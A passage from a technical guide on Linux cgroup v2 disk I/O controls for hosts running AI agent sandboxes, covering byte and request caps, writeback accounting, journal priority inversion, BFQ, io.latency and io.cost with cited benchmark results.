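A request has to satisfy the cap of every group above it, just as a new task does. If ten sandboxes are each capped at 100 MiB per second and their parent is capped at 400 MiB per second, any four can run at full speed while the others are idle, but all ten have to share the 400 when they are all active.

When requests from several sandboxes wait at the parent, the kernel takes one from each in turn, so a sandbox with a long backlog can't block the others. Each turn allows one request regardless of its size, so a sandbox that reads in 1 MiB requests would get up to 256 times as many bytes as one that reads in 4 KiB requests, unless its own cap limited it first.

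None of this applies to version 1. In that version, the kernel treats every group as if it were directly below the root, which Goyal (2010) calls a "broken flat hierarchy" in a source comment in *blk throttle*. A cap on sandboxes would therefore not limit sandbox-1. An operator on version 1 can protect the host only by keeping the sum of the individual caps low enough.

### Why bytes and requests both need a cap

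At 100 MiB per second, a sandbox can still issue 25,600 requests of 4 KiB each second. With only a request cap of 1,000 per second, it can read 1,000 MiB per second in requests of 1 MiB. Setting both closes both gaps:

| Caps on reads | Requests of 4 KiB | Requests of 1 MiB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MiB/s only | 25,600 per second (100 MiB/s) | 100 per second (100 MiB/s) |
| 1,000 requests/s only | 1,000 per second (3.9 MiB/s) | 1,000 per second (1,000 MiB/s) |
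| both | 1,000 per second (3.9 MiB/s) | 100 per second (100 MiB/s) |

With both caps in place, the request cap binds first for requests smaller than about 102 KiB, and the byte cap for larger ones.

The gap is widest on hard disks, which must move a mechanical arm between scattered reads. *Seeking Cost-Optimal Infrastructure Size for Distributed Filesystems* (Tosato, Pasianotto and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a 22 TB hard disk that read 252 MiB per second sequentially but averaged only 414 random reads per second. At 4 KiB each, those random reads total 1.6 MiB per second. A sandbox reading small files from all over such a disk could saturate it while using less than 2% of a 100 MiB/s cap.

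On this disk, a request cap that limits random reads can also make sequential reads needlessly slow. An operator might set riops to 100 to leave most of the disk's 414 random reads per second for others. But when a program reads a file from start to finish, the kernel often fetches it in requests of 128 KiB, and 100 of those per second amount to only 12.5 MiB per second. The sandbox would then copy a large file at a twentieth of the disk's speed, even though sequential reading puts little strain on the disk.

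No combination of byte and request caps avoids this, because neither bytes nor requests measure how much work a disk has to do. Heo, whose *blkcg* patch added a controller based on estimates of that work, writes that both measures can be wrong by orders of magnitude, depending on the device and access pattern. Fixed caps still limit the damage a sandbox can do, but they leave capacity unused when its neighbours are idle.

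### Slow commands, timeouts and processes that cannot die

A test suite that loads 1.2 GB of libraries and data needs 0.6 seconds to read them from a drive that reads 2 GB per second, but 12 seconds under a cap of 100 MB per second.

The delay produces no error, so an agent whose framework stops tool calls after 10 seconds would see only a timeout and might look for a nonexistent endless loop in the code.

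A retry may finish in time if data that the first attempt read through the cache is still in memory, because the retry then needs to read less from the disk. But if the framework stopped waiting for the first attempt without killing it, both attempts share the same bandwidth allowance and each runs more slowly.

A process delayed by a cap, like one waiting for a saturated disk, usually can't act on SIGKILL until its request completes. The process viewer marks it with a D, for uninterruptible sleep. With a cap of 1 MiB per second and 60 MiB of requests in the queue, the wait could last a minute.

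The operator can shorten the wait by raising the cap. In the current source, the kernel recalculates the waiting times of queued requests as soon as io.max changes. Setting its fields to "max" releases the whole backlog to the disk at once, so a moderate increase is safer on a busy host.

### Telling a cap from a saturated disk

A throttled sandbox looks much the same to a user as a saturated disk. The kernel counts refused forks in pids.events but has no similarly simple count of delayed requests, so the operator has to infer the cause from two other files.

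The first is io.stat, which keeps running totals for each disk: bytes read and written (rbytes, wbytes), read and write requests (rios, wios), and the same for discards, the commands that tell a drive which blocks it may erase. Two readings give a rate. If rbytes rises by 1,048,576,000 in ten seconds, the sandbox is reading 104,857,600 bytes per second, which is the cap set above. A rate that stays at the cap is a strong sign of throttling.

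Dividing bytes by requests gives the average request size, which helps identify whether a byte cap or a request cap is responsible for a slowdown. In Heo's sample output, 353 requests wrote 314,773,504 bytes to one disk, an average of about 870 KiB per request. Writes that large would reach a typical byte cap long before a request cap.

The second file is io.pressure. A sandbox that spends most of its time waiting might show this:

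```
some avg10=92.10 avg60=71.45 avg300=20.08 total=48211034
full avg10=88.73 avg60=66.02 avg300=18.51 total=44107712
```

The "some" line gives the percentage of time in which at least one of the group's tasks was waiting for disk I/O. The "full" line gives the percentage in which every task that had work to do was waiting, so the sandbox got nothing done. The three averages cover the last 10 seconds, 60 seconds and 5 minutes, and the total is in microseconds. Here the sandbox has been almost completely stalled for ten seconds, and the lower five-minute average means the stalling began recently.

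Pressure figures include time spent waiting because of a cap as well as time spent waiting for the disk itself. The operator can separate the two by comparing the sandbox with a group that uses the same disk without a cap, such as system.slice:

| Sandbox's rate in io.stat | Sandbox's pressure | Pressure in system.slice | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| at its cap | high | low | the sandbox's own cap |
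| below its cap | high | low | a parent's cap |
| below its cap | high | high | a saturated disk |

The comparison works only if the host's services are using the disk at the time. An alarm on the host-wide file, /proc/pressure/io, can also be misleading, because one throttled sandbox can push its "some" figure close to 100 while the disk has plenty of capacity left.

### Byte caps in an experiment on Ceph

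Tosato and colleagues used bandwidth caps to find out how much speed a storage system would lose with slower disks. They tested Ceph, a file system that spreads its data over many machines. Their system had ten servers with twelve hard disks each, and a program in its own Podman container managed each disk. The researchers capped those containers at rates from 100 to 275 MB per second, in steps of 25. Six client machines then read and wrote 384 files of 16 GB, bypassing caches wherever possible. The results below are for files stored in two copies.

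| Workload | Cap of 275 MB/s | Cap of 100 MB/s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reads | 2.27 GiB/s | 2.20 GiB/s | −3%, within the noise |
| Sequential writes | 3.40 GiB/s | 2.12 GiB/s | −38% |
| Random reads | 8,870 per second | 4,620 per second | −48% |
| Random writes | 8,480 per second | 10,050 per second | +19% |

The sequential reads totaled 2.2 GiB per second across 120 disks, or about 19 MiB per second per disk, which is far below even the lowest cap.

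Sequential writes slowed down at the lowest cap even though they used well under half of the bandwidth it allowed. Ceph stored two copies of each write, so 2.12 GiB per second of writes came to about 36 MiB per second for each disk. Writing probably slowed down because the load came in bursts and fell unevenly on the disks, and because Ceph has to wait for both copies of each write. Agent workloads also tend to come in bursts, so a cap well above a sandbox's average traffic may still slow it down.

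The loss of nearly half in random reads is harder to explain. Even at the highest cap, each disk handled only about 74 client reads per second, or 0.3 MiB per second at 4 KiB each, so a byte cap of 100 MB per second should have made no difference. The researchers suspect that latency plays a part, but they also say that the caps didn't change the disks' latency. Ceph may have read more from the disks than the clients requested. Anyone estimating the effect from the application's own requests would have expected no loss, and it showed up only in a test with the real workload.

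## Buffered writes and shared file systems

A buffered write succeeds as soon as the data is in memory. There is no disk request yet, so io.max has nothing to delay. Compilers, package managers and most scripts that agents write use buffered writes. A sandbox with a low write cap can therefore appear to write a gigabyte at full speed, and the delay comes later, often during a different tool call and sometimes in a different sandbox.

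### From the page cache to the disk

The kernel keeps file data in the page cache, a part of memory divided into pages, usually 4 KiB each. Suppose a test runner in sandbox-1 writes a 200 MiB report.

1. The kernel copies the data into the page cache and counts the new pages toward sandbox-1's memory.
2. It marks each page dirty, which means that the page is newer than the copy on disk. It also marks the file's inode, the kernel's record of that file, and the runner carries on.
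3. It attaches the inode to a writeback structure that belongs to sandbox-1's memory group. *cgroup v2 buffer io* (2024), a walk through the kernel source, shows that the kernel creates this structure if the group doesn't have one yet.
4. Later, a kernel thread turns the dirty pages into write requests and labels them with sandbox-1's group.
5. The requests reach the block layer, where the cap finally applies.

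The kernel thread starts writing data to disk when dirty memory passes a background limit, when pages have been dirty for about 30 seconds, or when a program requests it. If the agent deletes the report within a few seconds, the data may never reach the disk.

A program can also map a file into its memory and change it there without making any write calls. Upsun's *how we caught a silent io storm before it hit production* (2026), an incident report from a hosting company, describes a logging service that made 21 writes in five seconds while the kernel wrote 64 MB per second to disk for it. An operator who traces a sandbox's system calls can miss nearly all of its disk traffic.

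### Charging writeback to the right sandbox

By the fourth step, the test runner may have exited. The request comes from a kernel thread in the root group, so only the record of whose memory held the page links it to the sandbox. Version 1 kept memory and disk groups in separate trees, so the kernel could not use that record to find the sandbox's disk group and charged all writeback to the root group. Heo (2015), in the *writeback* patch set that fixed the problem for version 2, called the disk controller "severely crippled" because it could limit only reads and direct writes. On a version 1 host, a write cap of 1 MiB per second still does not slow an ordinary file copy.

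In version 2, enabling the disk controller for a group automatically enables the memory controller, so each page's memory group maps to one disk group. This mapping requires both controllers to be in the version 2 tree. If a host runs both versions and memory is still under version 1, the kernel charges buffered writes to the root group instead.

The file system must also support the labelling in the fourth step. Heo's current documentation lists ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs as supported. On any other file system, including ZFS, writeback is attributed to the root group, so the sandbox's cap doesn't apply to it. The list may be out of date. Sandeen (2020), in a *doc* patch that added f2fs and xfs, remarked that developers often forget to update it. Some features of a supported file system can also prevent the labelling. Heo (2015), in a *writeback, blkio* patch, gives the example of journaled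 data mode, an ext4 option that writes file contents to the journal as well as to their final location.

A timed write is a more reliable check than the list. Under a write cap of 50 MiB per second, this command in the sandbox should take about ten seconds:

```
dd if=/dev/urandom of=testfile bs=1M count=500 conv=fsync
```

The last option makes the command wait until the data is on disk. If the command finishes in two seconds and wbytes in the sandbox's io.stat has barely increased, the kernel is attributing the writes to another group.

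### Two sandboxes and one file

The memory controller records an owner for every page, but writeback works on whole files. The kernel therefore assigns each file's inode to one group and charges that group for all of the file's writeback. Pages in the file that belong to other groups are "foreign pages" in Heo's documentation. If one of those other groups accounts for most of the file's writeback over a period, the kernel reassigns the inode to that group.

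The transfer works well when one writer replaces another, as when a host service unpacks a repository before an agent starts to edit it. Some files might then begin under the host service's group and move to the sandbox's group after several seconds of disk traffic. Without the detection, according to the *writeback* commit that introduced it, a single foreign page could cause gigabytes of later writeback to go to the wrong group.

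Write accounting works badly when two sandboxes write to the same file at once. Suppose sandbox-1 and sandbox-2 share a build log, and the kernel has assigned it to sandbox-1. If sandbox-2 writes 40 MiB per second to the log, that traffic counts against sandbox-1's write cap rather than sandbox-2's. Heo says a significant portion of the traffic is likely to be counted against the wrong sandbox in such cases and recommends avoiding them. The sandboxes can also block each other, because a program usually holds a lock on the file while it writes, and the kernel may make it wait for writeback before it releases the lock.

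Agents don't often need to write to the same file, but operators sometimes give them a shared package cache or database to save time. A read-only cache avoids shared writes, as does a separate writable copy for each sandbox.

### How much a sandbox can write at memory speed

The kernel allows dirty pages to accumulate up to a limit and then makes the writing program wait. By default, background writeback starts at 10% of available memory, and the limit is 20%. For a sandbox with 8 GiB of memory and a write cap of 50 MiB per second, the largest possible backlog is:

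8 GiB × 0.20 = 1.6 GiB ≈ 1,638 MiB

1,638 MiB ÷ 50 MiB/s ≈ 33 s

A program could write those 1.6 GiB in about a second, and the kernel would take another half minute to get them to disk. If the program keeps writing, it slows to roughly the capped rate.

The true limit is usually lower because the percentage applies to available memory (free memory plus file data that the kernel could drop), not to the sandbox's whole allowance. If the agent's programs occupy 5 GiB, only 3 GiB is left, and the limit falls to about 0.6 GiB, or 12 seconds of writing at the cap. The kernel also starts to slow a writer before the limit, about halfway between the two percentages.

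A host-wide limit also applies, and Heo notes that the kernel enforces whichever of the two is more restrictive. If the host has 20 GiB of available memory, all sandboxes together can hold about 4 GiB of dirty pages. Three sandboxes with backlogs of 1.3 GiB each would nearly reach that limit, and every other program on the host would then lose much of the benefit of buffering.

An operator can reduce the backlog by lowering the sandbox's memory limit or the host-wide setting vm.dirty_ratio. With vm.dirty_ratio at 5%, the 8 GiB sandbox could hold at most 410 MiB of unwritten data, which takes 8 seconds to write out. Linux can also set the limit in bytes, with vm.dirty_bytes, but this can cause trouble on a host with many sandboxes.

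Upsun ran into this after moving hosts with hundreds of containers each from version 1 to version 2. The company had set vm.dirty_bytes to 100 MB years earlier, and under version 1 all containers had shared that allowance. Version 2 converts the figure into a fraction of the host's memory and applies the fraction to each group. On a host with 124 GB, a container with 768 MB got about 0.6 MB:

100 MB × (768 MB ÷ 124 GB) ≈ 0.6 MB

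The logging service in each container kept about 192 MB of files mapped into memory and was always over this limit, so the kernel wrote the service's pages out almost as fast as the service changed them. Logging traffic across the host rose from about 22 MB per second to more than 500, and databases in the same containers slowed down. Upsun switched the running containers to a limit of 10%, or about 77 MB per container, and disk writes per process immediately fell roughly a hundredfold. Because the effect was immediate and required no restarts, Upsun's explanation is convincing, even though the evidence comes from a single operator.

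The file memory.stat shows how much data a sandbox has yet to finish writing to disk. Its file_dirty entry counts bytes waiting for writeback, and file_writeback counts bytes already being written. Dividing their sum by the write cap gives a rough estimate of how long the remaining writes will take.

### fsync and deleted sandboxes

A program that needs its data to survive a crash calls fsync, which returns only when the file's data is on disk. Databases, package managers and Git all use it. For the file with the 1.6 GiB backlog, fsync can take the full 33 seconds. Calling fsync on a small file may also be slow, because its writes join the same queue as the large file's.

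The agent can easily blame the wrong command for a delay. For example, one tool call generates a large dataset and returns within a second or two, and the next commits a three-line change to Git and hangs for half a minute. The first call caused the delay, even though it had already reported success, and nothing is wrong with Git or the repository.

Killing every process in a sandbox doesn't clear its backlog of writes, because dirty pages belong to files and stay in memory after the writer exits. Requests already waiting at the cap also stay queued. A *blkcg* patch by Zhou (2018) made the kernel keep a deleted group's disk records until its writeback finishes.

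Deleting the group used to remove its io.max file but leave the old cap on the waiting requests, so operators couldn't speed up the queue. A *block* patch by Li, which Axboe accepted in October 2024, changed the kernel to cancel the cap when the group is deleted and send the queue to the disk at once. If 1 GiB is waiting, a disk that writes 250 MiB per second will be busy for about four seconds. Many sandboxes finishing together could cause a longer stall, although a cap on their parent group should still limit the traffic.

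For a disposable sandbox, the operator can avoid most of these writes by deleting the files before removing the control group. The kernel discards a deleted file's dirty pages once no program has the file open. It still has to finish any writes already in progress, so the deletion may hang under a very low cap. Raising the cap moderately before the clean-up shortens the wait.

### When a cap slows the neighbours

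Most file systems keep a journal, a log in which they record changes to directories, file sizes and other metadata before making them, so that a crash can't leave the disk in an inconsistent state. All sandboxes on one file system share its journal, and the file system groups their changes together in batches called transactions.

Suppose sandbox-1 has 300 MiB of new file data waiting to be written under a cap of 10 MiB per second. Sandbox-2 then commits a few kilobytes to Git, which calls fsync and forces the current journal transaction to finish. In ext4's default mode, the data of new files must be on disk before the journal can record the files as complete. If sandbox-1's files are in the same transaction, sandbox-2 may wait up to 30 seconds for sandbox-1's data. The disk could have written that data in a second or two, so the cap causes nearly all of the delay.

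Engineers call it priority inversion when important work waits for less important work that holds something it needs. *IO Control*, part of Meta's documentation for its resource-control tools, warns of the same effect with metadata and recommends the exception for metadata that bandwidth caps now make.

That exception is recent. Yu (2024) demonstrated the problem in a *blk-throttle* patch by capping an ext4 disk at 1 MiB per second, writing 16 MiB and, four seconds later, creating and syncing a directory and an empty file. The second step took 14 seconds before the patch and 0.1 seconds after it, because the patch lets metadata pass first. The test put all the traffic in one group, so it shows the delay from a shared queue rather than the effect on a separate sandbox, but another sandbox that needs the same metadata would also have to wait for it.

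Yu's commit added the change to the main kernel in Linux 6.12. Hosts running earlier versions may also have it, because distributors copy fixes into them. For example, the patch series *cgroupv2 io bugfix patches* brings both Yu's change and Li's to the openEuler distribution.

Yu's patch does not remove the delay in the Git example, because sandbox-1's 300 MiB is ordinary file data and is still subject to the cap. This helps explain an apparent conflict between Heo, who lists five file systems that support writeback by group, and Facebook, which says btrfs is the only modern one with full support for I/O control. A file system can label every write with the correct group and still make one group wait for another's writes.

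Inversion can also occur without any caps. Chinner (2019) found that XFS was slow to write its log (its journal) because a general throttle in the block layer was holding back log writes behind a large volume of other metadata writes. So when a sandbox's neighbours stall, its cap may not be the cause. An operator can test this by briefly raising the cap.

The most thorough remedy is to give each sandbox its own file system on its own logical volume. Sandbox-1's backlog then delays only its own journal, and the volumes can still share a physical disk with a cap on each group. This setup takes more work and leaves some unused space on every volume.

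A cheaper version puts each file system inside a large image file, which the kernel presents as a disk through a loop device. The image files still depend partly on the journal of the shared file system that holds them, though allocating each file's full size in advance reduces this dependence. This version also needs a recent kernel because, according to Upsun, Linux has attributed loop-device traffic to the container only since about version 5.15.

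When sandboxes must share a file system, a very low write cap can do more harm than good. With a cap of 100 MiB per second instead of 10, writing the same 300 MiB would delay the neighbouring sandbox for 3 seconds instead of 30.

### Overlay file systems

A container's overlay combines a read-only image with a writable directory. Buffered writes are charged correctly only if the file system holding that directory supports it, as ext4 does. Separate writable directories on the same ext4 file system share its journal, so an overlay doesn't prevent priority inversion.

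Overlays can write much more data than a program asked for. When a program first changes a file from the image, the kernel copies the whole file into the writable directory and normally waits until the copy is on disk. Adding one line to a 2 GiB file under a cap of 50 MiB per second could therefore take about 41 seconds. On btrfs, and on xfs with the right options, the kernel can often avoid the copy by letting both files share disk blocks.

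Disposable sandboxes can mount the overlay with the "volatile" option, which makes it skip syncing. Git and the package manager then don't wait for the disk, but a host crash may leave the writable directory unusable. This is reasonable if the operator would throw the sandbox away after a crash anyway.

### Memory-backed files and swap

A memory-backed file system such as tmpfs, which many containers use for /dev/shm and some for /tmp, keeps files only in memory. Writing to it creates no disk requests, so it suits builds that create and delete many temporary files. However, the files count toward the sandbox's memory limit, and the kernel can't drop them as it can cached copies of files on disk. If an agent unpacks a 6 GiB archive into a tmpfs /tmp under an 8 GiB limit, its next compiler run may fail for lack of memory.

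When memory runs short, the kernel can move tmpfs files and programs' working data to swap space, which is usually on a disk. A program that never reads or writes a file can therefore cause heavy disk traffic. Facebook's demonstration combines a program that keeps allocating memory with one that reads at random. According to the documentation, the two together can overwhelm even high-end enterprise drives.

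Bandwidth caps work poorly for swap. *IOCost* (Heo, Schatzberg and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two groups of processes share a machine. Group A leaks memory until the machine runs low. Group B then requests a little memory, and the kernel has to write some of A's memory to swap to make room. Charging that write to B would penalize B for A's leak. Charging it to A is fair, but if A is over its cap and the kernel delays the write, B has to wait for its memory.

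Since Yu's change, swap traffic gets the same exception as metadata. The charge delays only the group's later ordinary requests, so a program that leaks memory and does no other disk work may never be slowed. IOCost, the controller the paper describes, prevents this by briefly pausing the program itself.

Limiting swap is simpler. Writing "0" to a group's memory.swap.max file stops the kernel from swapping out the sandbox's memory. If the sandbox leaks memory, it then reaches its memory limit, and the kernel kills one of its processes instead of filling the disk's queue. Some disk traffic still remains, because near the limit the kernel drops cached program files and has to read them again when the programs run. The read cap applies to these ordinary reads, so a sandbox that is short of memory may become very slow without disturbing other sandboxes much.

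## Weights, latency targets and cost models instead of fixed caps

A bandwidth cap stays the same when the disk's load or speed changes. It leaves spare capacity unused, and ten sandboxes capped at 100 MiB per second can still saturate a disk that has temporarily slowed to 400 MiB per second. Linux offers three other controls, which adapt to demand. BFQ divides the disk's traffic by weight, io.latency holds some groups back when others have to wait too long, and io.cost divides the disk's time based on an estimate of how much each request uses.

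### The case against fixed caps

A container with a fixed bandwidth cap can't catch up in a busy moment on what it left unused in a quiet one. Engineers at Samsung saw the effect when they capped four containers sharing a fast solid-state drive in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2.5 : 1. Because the programs' demand rose and fell, the containers actually received bandwidth in the ratio 9.9 : 2.2 : 1.2 : 1. *Improving I/O Resource Sharing of Linux Cgroup for NVMe SSDs* (Ahn, La and Kim, 2016) reports these results and describes a remedy called weight-based dynamic throttling for drives that use NVMe, the interface on most fast solid-state drives.

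As with hard disks, caps are a poor measure of the work a solid-state drive does. A request cap counts a 1 MiB read the same as a 4 KiB read, while a byte cap counts it as 256 times as much. On an example drive in Heo and colleagues' 2022 paper on io.cost, the larger read takes about 19 times as much of the drive's time as the smaller one.

The load also depends on what the drive is doing internally. Flash memory can't overwrite data in place, so the drive writes each new version somewhere else. To recover the old space, it copies out whatever data in a large block is still current, then erases the block. This is called garbage collection, and the ratio of physical writes to requested writes is called write amplification. If the ratio is 3, a sandbox that writes 50 MB per second makes the drive write 150 MB per second. The ratio tends to rise as the drive fills up and as writes become more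 scattered, so a cap that was safe on a new drive may be too high a year later.

Even healthy drives can be erratic. Training slides by Heo (2022) show benchmark output from a drive whose reads typically took about 0.2 milliseconds but whose slowest read took 283. According to a talk on io.cost at SCALE (2024), a Linux conference, a single bandwidth cap can be too high and too low at the same time. It may be too high for scattered small reads during garbage collection and too low for one large file on an otherwise idle drive.

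The problem grows with the number of machines. Meta had roughly thirty kinds of storage device when Heo and colleagues wrote their paper, and most of the common models each made up less than 14% of the fleet. Fixed caps would have required a separate setting for every application on every kind of device, and they called the attempt "inefficient, brittle and ultimately intractable". The problem is much smaller for an operator with three identical servers.

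### The case for fixed caps

A cap takes little overhead to enforce and makes run times easier to predict than a share does. Suppose a test suite needs 4 seconds of a disk's full bandwidth. Under equal weights, it takes 4 seconds when its sandbox is alone and 40 when nine others are busy. If each sandbox is instead capped at a tenth of the disk's speed, the suite takes about 40 seconds every time. That is slower on average, but an operator who has to set a time limit for tool calls or wants to compare two agents fairly may prefer it. The prediction holds only while the disk can sustain the sum of the caps.

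The main advantage of a fixed cap against hostile code is that it applies even when the disk is otherwise idle. A work-conserving control would give a lone sandbox the disk's full bandwidth. At 400 MB per second, that sandbox could write 1.44 TB in an hour, compared with 180 GB under a cap of 50 MB per second. The drive may then be busy with garbage collection when a neighbour starts work, and the neighbour's weight cannot reduce the work the drive has already accepted.

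### BFQ and shares of traffic

BFQ (Budget Fair Queueing) is an I/O scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides the order in which waiting requests go to a disk. It serves groups in turn and lets each read or write an amount of data proportional to its weight, which the operator sets in the file io.bfq.weight. If a group has no requests, BFQ gives its turn to the others, so it is work-conserving.

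BFQ counts sectors, which have a fixed size in bytes, so it has the same measuring problem as a byte cap. The 22 TB hard disk that Tosato and colleagues tested takes about 150 times as long to read a megabyte in scattered 4 KiB pieces as in one run. If BFQ gives a scattered reader and a sequential reader equal amounts of data, the scattered reader takes nearly all of the disk's time. Heo and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern on a hard disk, where BFQ kept to a 2:1 ratio when both programs read sequentially but strongly favoured the scattered reader when only one did.

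BFQ's processing overhead becomes a problem on fast drives. Ren, Doekemeijer and colleagues reported in *BFQ, Multiqueue-Deadline, or Kyber?* (2024) that Linux's I/O schedulers can add up to 63.4% overhead. They also found that BFQ can still shorten the slowest 1% of requests on these drives when other programs interfere. A few extra microseconds per request hardly matter on a hard disk that handles a few hundred requests per second.

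### Latency targets with io.latency

With io.latency, the operator sets a latency target, which is the longest time a group's requests should take. If they take longer, the kernel slows groups with looser targets by reducing how many requests each may have in progress. Heo and colleagues give the example of two groups with targets of 5 and 10 milliseconds. When the first group's requests take more than 5 milliseconds, the kernel slows the second group.

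On an agent host, the operator could protect the host's services by giving system.slice the 5-millisecond target and the sandboxes group the 10-millisecond one. Logging and remote login would then take precedence over all the agents together.

io.latency can't share a disk among the agents. Sandboxes normally have equal priority, and if they all have the same target, the kernel has no group with a looser target to throttle. Meta replaced io.latency largely for this reason, and because the right target depended on both the drive and the program. A target that is too strict slows the other groups for no benefit, and one that is too loose takes effect only after the group it protects has slowed down. The paper calls finding settings that isolate groups without wasting capacity "nearly unmanageable" across a varied fleet.

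### How io.cost charges a request

The third control, io.cost, divides a disk's capacity by weight, as Linux has long done with processor time. A processor's scheduler can measure how long each program runs. But a disk handles many requests at once and doesn't report how much of its capacity each one used, so io.cost estimates it.

The estimate comes from a model of the disk. In the standard model, the cost of a request has a fixed part and a part that grows with size:

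cost = base cost + cost per byte × size

The base cost depends on whether the request is a read or a write and whether it continues from the group's previous request or jumps elsewhere. The operator doesn't enter these costs directly. A benchmark measures six speeds, and the kernel converts them. The drive in the example reads 488,636,629 bytes per second sequentially and handles 8,518 random 4 KiB reads per second:

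cost per byte = 1 s ÷ 488,636,629 ≈ 2.05 ns

base cost of a random read = (1 s ÷ 8,518) − (4,096 × 2.05 ns) ≈ 109 µs

The cost model therefore counts a random 4 KiB read as about 117 microseconds and a random 1 MiB read as about 2,255 microseconds, which gives the factor of 19.

This figure measures how much of the disk's time a request occupies, not how long the program will wait. If the figure is 20 milliseconds, the disk can serve 50 such requests per second, but each may take much longer to finish if the disk is working on several at once.

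Suppose sandbox-1 makes such a request.

1. The kernel works out the absolute cost from the model, here 20 milliseconds.
2. It looks up the sandbox's share of the whole disk. If sandboxes and system.slice have equal weights, each gets half. If sandbox-1 has a weight of 200 and its siblings' weights add up to 300, it gets two fifths of that half, a share of 0.2.
3. It divides the absolute cost by the share. The relative cost is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 milliseconds.
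4. It compares this with the sandbox's budget. The kernel keeps one virtual clock for the disk, which runs continuously, and one for each group, which moves forward by the relative cost whenever the group issues a request. The distance by which the group's clock lags behind the disk's is its budget.
5. If the budget covers the relative cost, the request goes to the disk at once. Otherwise it waits. With a budget of 60 milliseconds, sandbox-1 waits until the disk's clock has advanced another 40.

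In the long run, the sandbox can issue one of these requests every 100 milliseconds, or ten per second. At 20 milliseconds each, they occupy the disk for 200 milliseconds of every second, which is a fifth of its time.

The virtual clock normally runs at real time, but the kernel can change its rate to correct errors in the model. If requests are waiting for budget while the disk is keeping up, the kernel speeds up the clock. At 150%, every group gains budget one and a half times as fast, and the wait in the example falls from 40 milliseconds to about 27. If the disk runs out of slots for new requests, or too many requests miss the operator's disk-wide latency target, the kernel slows the clock, which slows every group in proportion.

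Heo and colleagues tested this correction by deliberately entering wrong speeds during a run. When they entered half the true speeds, throughput dropped, then recovered as the clock rate roughly doubled. When they entered double the true speeds, the drive was overloaded and latency rose sharply until the clock slowed to about half its original rate.

### Unused budget and urgent requests

If a sandbox's group makes no requests for a full planning period, which lasts milliseconds, the kernel leaves it out when calculating shares. A sandbox that uses only part of its share needs a different method, which the paper calls donation.

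Suppose three sandboxes each have a weight of 100 and so a third of the disk, but sandbox-3 uses only a tenth of it. The kernel temporarily lowers sandbox-3's weight to a value w that gives it just that tenth:

w ÷ (w + 200) = 0.1, so w ≈ 22

The other two keep their weights of 100, but each now has 100 ÷ 222, or 45%, of the disk, so their requests use less of their budgets. A request with an absolute cost of 20 milliseconds now uses about 44 milliseconds of sandbox-1's budget, down from 60. The groups' shares still add up to one, so donation can't overload the disk. If sandbox-3 needs its share back, the kernel can restore its weight as soon as sandbox-3 makes a request, without waiting for the next planning period.

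Delaying swap writes and journal updates can hold up other sandboxes, so the kernel sends them to the disk immediately and records their cost as debt. If sandbox-1 has no budget left and the kernel writes out some of its memory at an absolute cost of 20 milliseconds, the sandbox's clock moves 100 milliseconds ahead of the disk's. Its ordinary requests then wait until the debt is cleared. If a group makes no ordinary requests, io.cost can briefly pause the program itself.

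Heo and colleagues tested the debt mechanism by removing it. They ran a simulated online service beside a program that used a lot of memory, and measured how quickly the service scaled up from 40% to 80% of its peak load. One modified version of io.cost did not count swap writes against any program, and another delayed them like any other request. The service took longer to scale up with both. With the normal version, the service scaled up about five times as fast as with BFQ.

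### Turning io.cost on

A weight in io.weight has no effect until the operator enables io.cost for the disk. The model and the latency targets describe the disk rather than any one group, so their files are in the root group:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "259:0 ctrl=user model=linear rbps=488636629 rseqiops=8932 \
  rrandiops=8518 wbps=427891549 wseqiops=28755 wrandiops=21940" > io.cost.model
echo "259:0 enable=1 ctrl=user rpct=95 rlat=75000 wpct=95 wlat=150000 \
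  min=50 max=150" > io.cost.qos
echo 200 > sandboxes/sandbox-1/io.weight
```

The second command uses the 75 and 150 millisecond thresholds from the kernel documentation's example and lets the virtual clock run at 50% to 150% of normal speed. These values are specific to particular drives.

Setting these parameters is hard. Heo counts about a dozen and calls tuning the latency targets challenging. The kernel's source tree includes a script that measures the six speeds with simple benchmarks, but a short benchmark can miss a drive's erratic behaviour. Meta therefore wrote a longer test, which runs a simulated service beside a memory leak at different clock rates and looks for a range that protects the service without wasting throughput. One run takes about six hours, according to the SCALE talk. An operator has to run the test once for each drive model, which is practical for a fleet of identical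 hosts but less so for a rented virtual machine whose disk may change without notice.

A badly configured io.cost can fail without any error. In the blog post *Cgroup V2 IO Controller Benchmarks* (2026), two groups with weights of 100 and 900 got 153 and 155 MB per second from direct I/O under the default settings. With buffered I/O, they got 57 and 442. The post attributes the direct I/O result to the kernel overriding the weights to meet its latency targets. That doesn't fit the design, in which missed targets slow the clock for every group without changing the weights. More likely, the default settings gave out more budget than the disk could serve, so requests queued inside the disk, where weights don't apply. Buffering may not explain the better result, because that run also used custom latency settings. The post's remedy was to fix the clock at 100%, which ties the total budget to the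 cost model. Whatever the cause, an operator should test the weights with two busy sandboxes before relying on them.

### Meta's results from 2022

The main evidence for io.cost comes from its developers and is partly out of date. Heo and colleagues used Linux 5.6 with io.cost changes from 5.15, and the fixed caps they compared io.cost with lacked the exception for file-system metadata added in Linux 6.12.

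One experiment tested proportional sharing, with a target split of 2 : 1 between two programs. Both issued random 4 KiB reads and slowed down whenever their median latency exceeded 200 microseconds, as an online service might. Fixed caps and io.cost both achieved the target, but BFQ gave the favoured program more than ten times as much as the other. The other program had responded to poor latency by issuing fewer reads, and BFQ gave its unused share to the favoured program. Compilers and test runners don't usually slow down in this way, so BFQ would probably do better with agents than this result suggests.

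In the next test, the favoured program paused for 100 microseconds after each read, which left much of the drive free. Under fixed caps, the second program got no more than before. Under io.cost and io.latency, it used the spare capacity, and the favoured program's reads still averaged less than 200 microseconds. BFQ let the second program do even more, but the favoured program's average rose to 250 microseconds, with a standard deviation of nearly a millisecond.

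A longer test more closely resembles a host full of sandboxes. Twelve copies of a coordination service similar to ZooKeeper shared five machines for six hours. Each copy periodically saved its whole database, causing a burst of writes, and one copy handled requests three times as large as the others'. The service was supposed to answer within one second. The table shows how often the eleven copies with normal-sized requests missed that target.

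| Control | Violations in six hours | Length |
|---|---|---|
| fixed caps | 78 | some lasted tens of seconds |
| io.latency | 31 | up to 7.8 seconds |
| BFQ | 13 | 2 to 5 seconds each |
| io.cost | 2 | 1.5 and 1.04 seconds |

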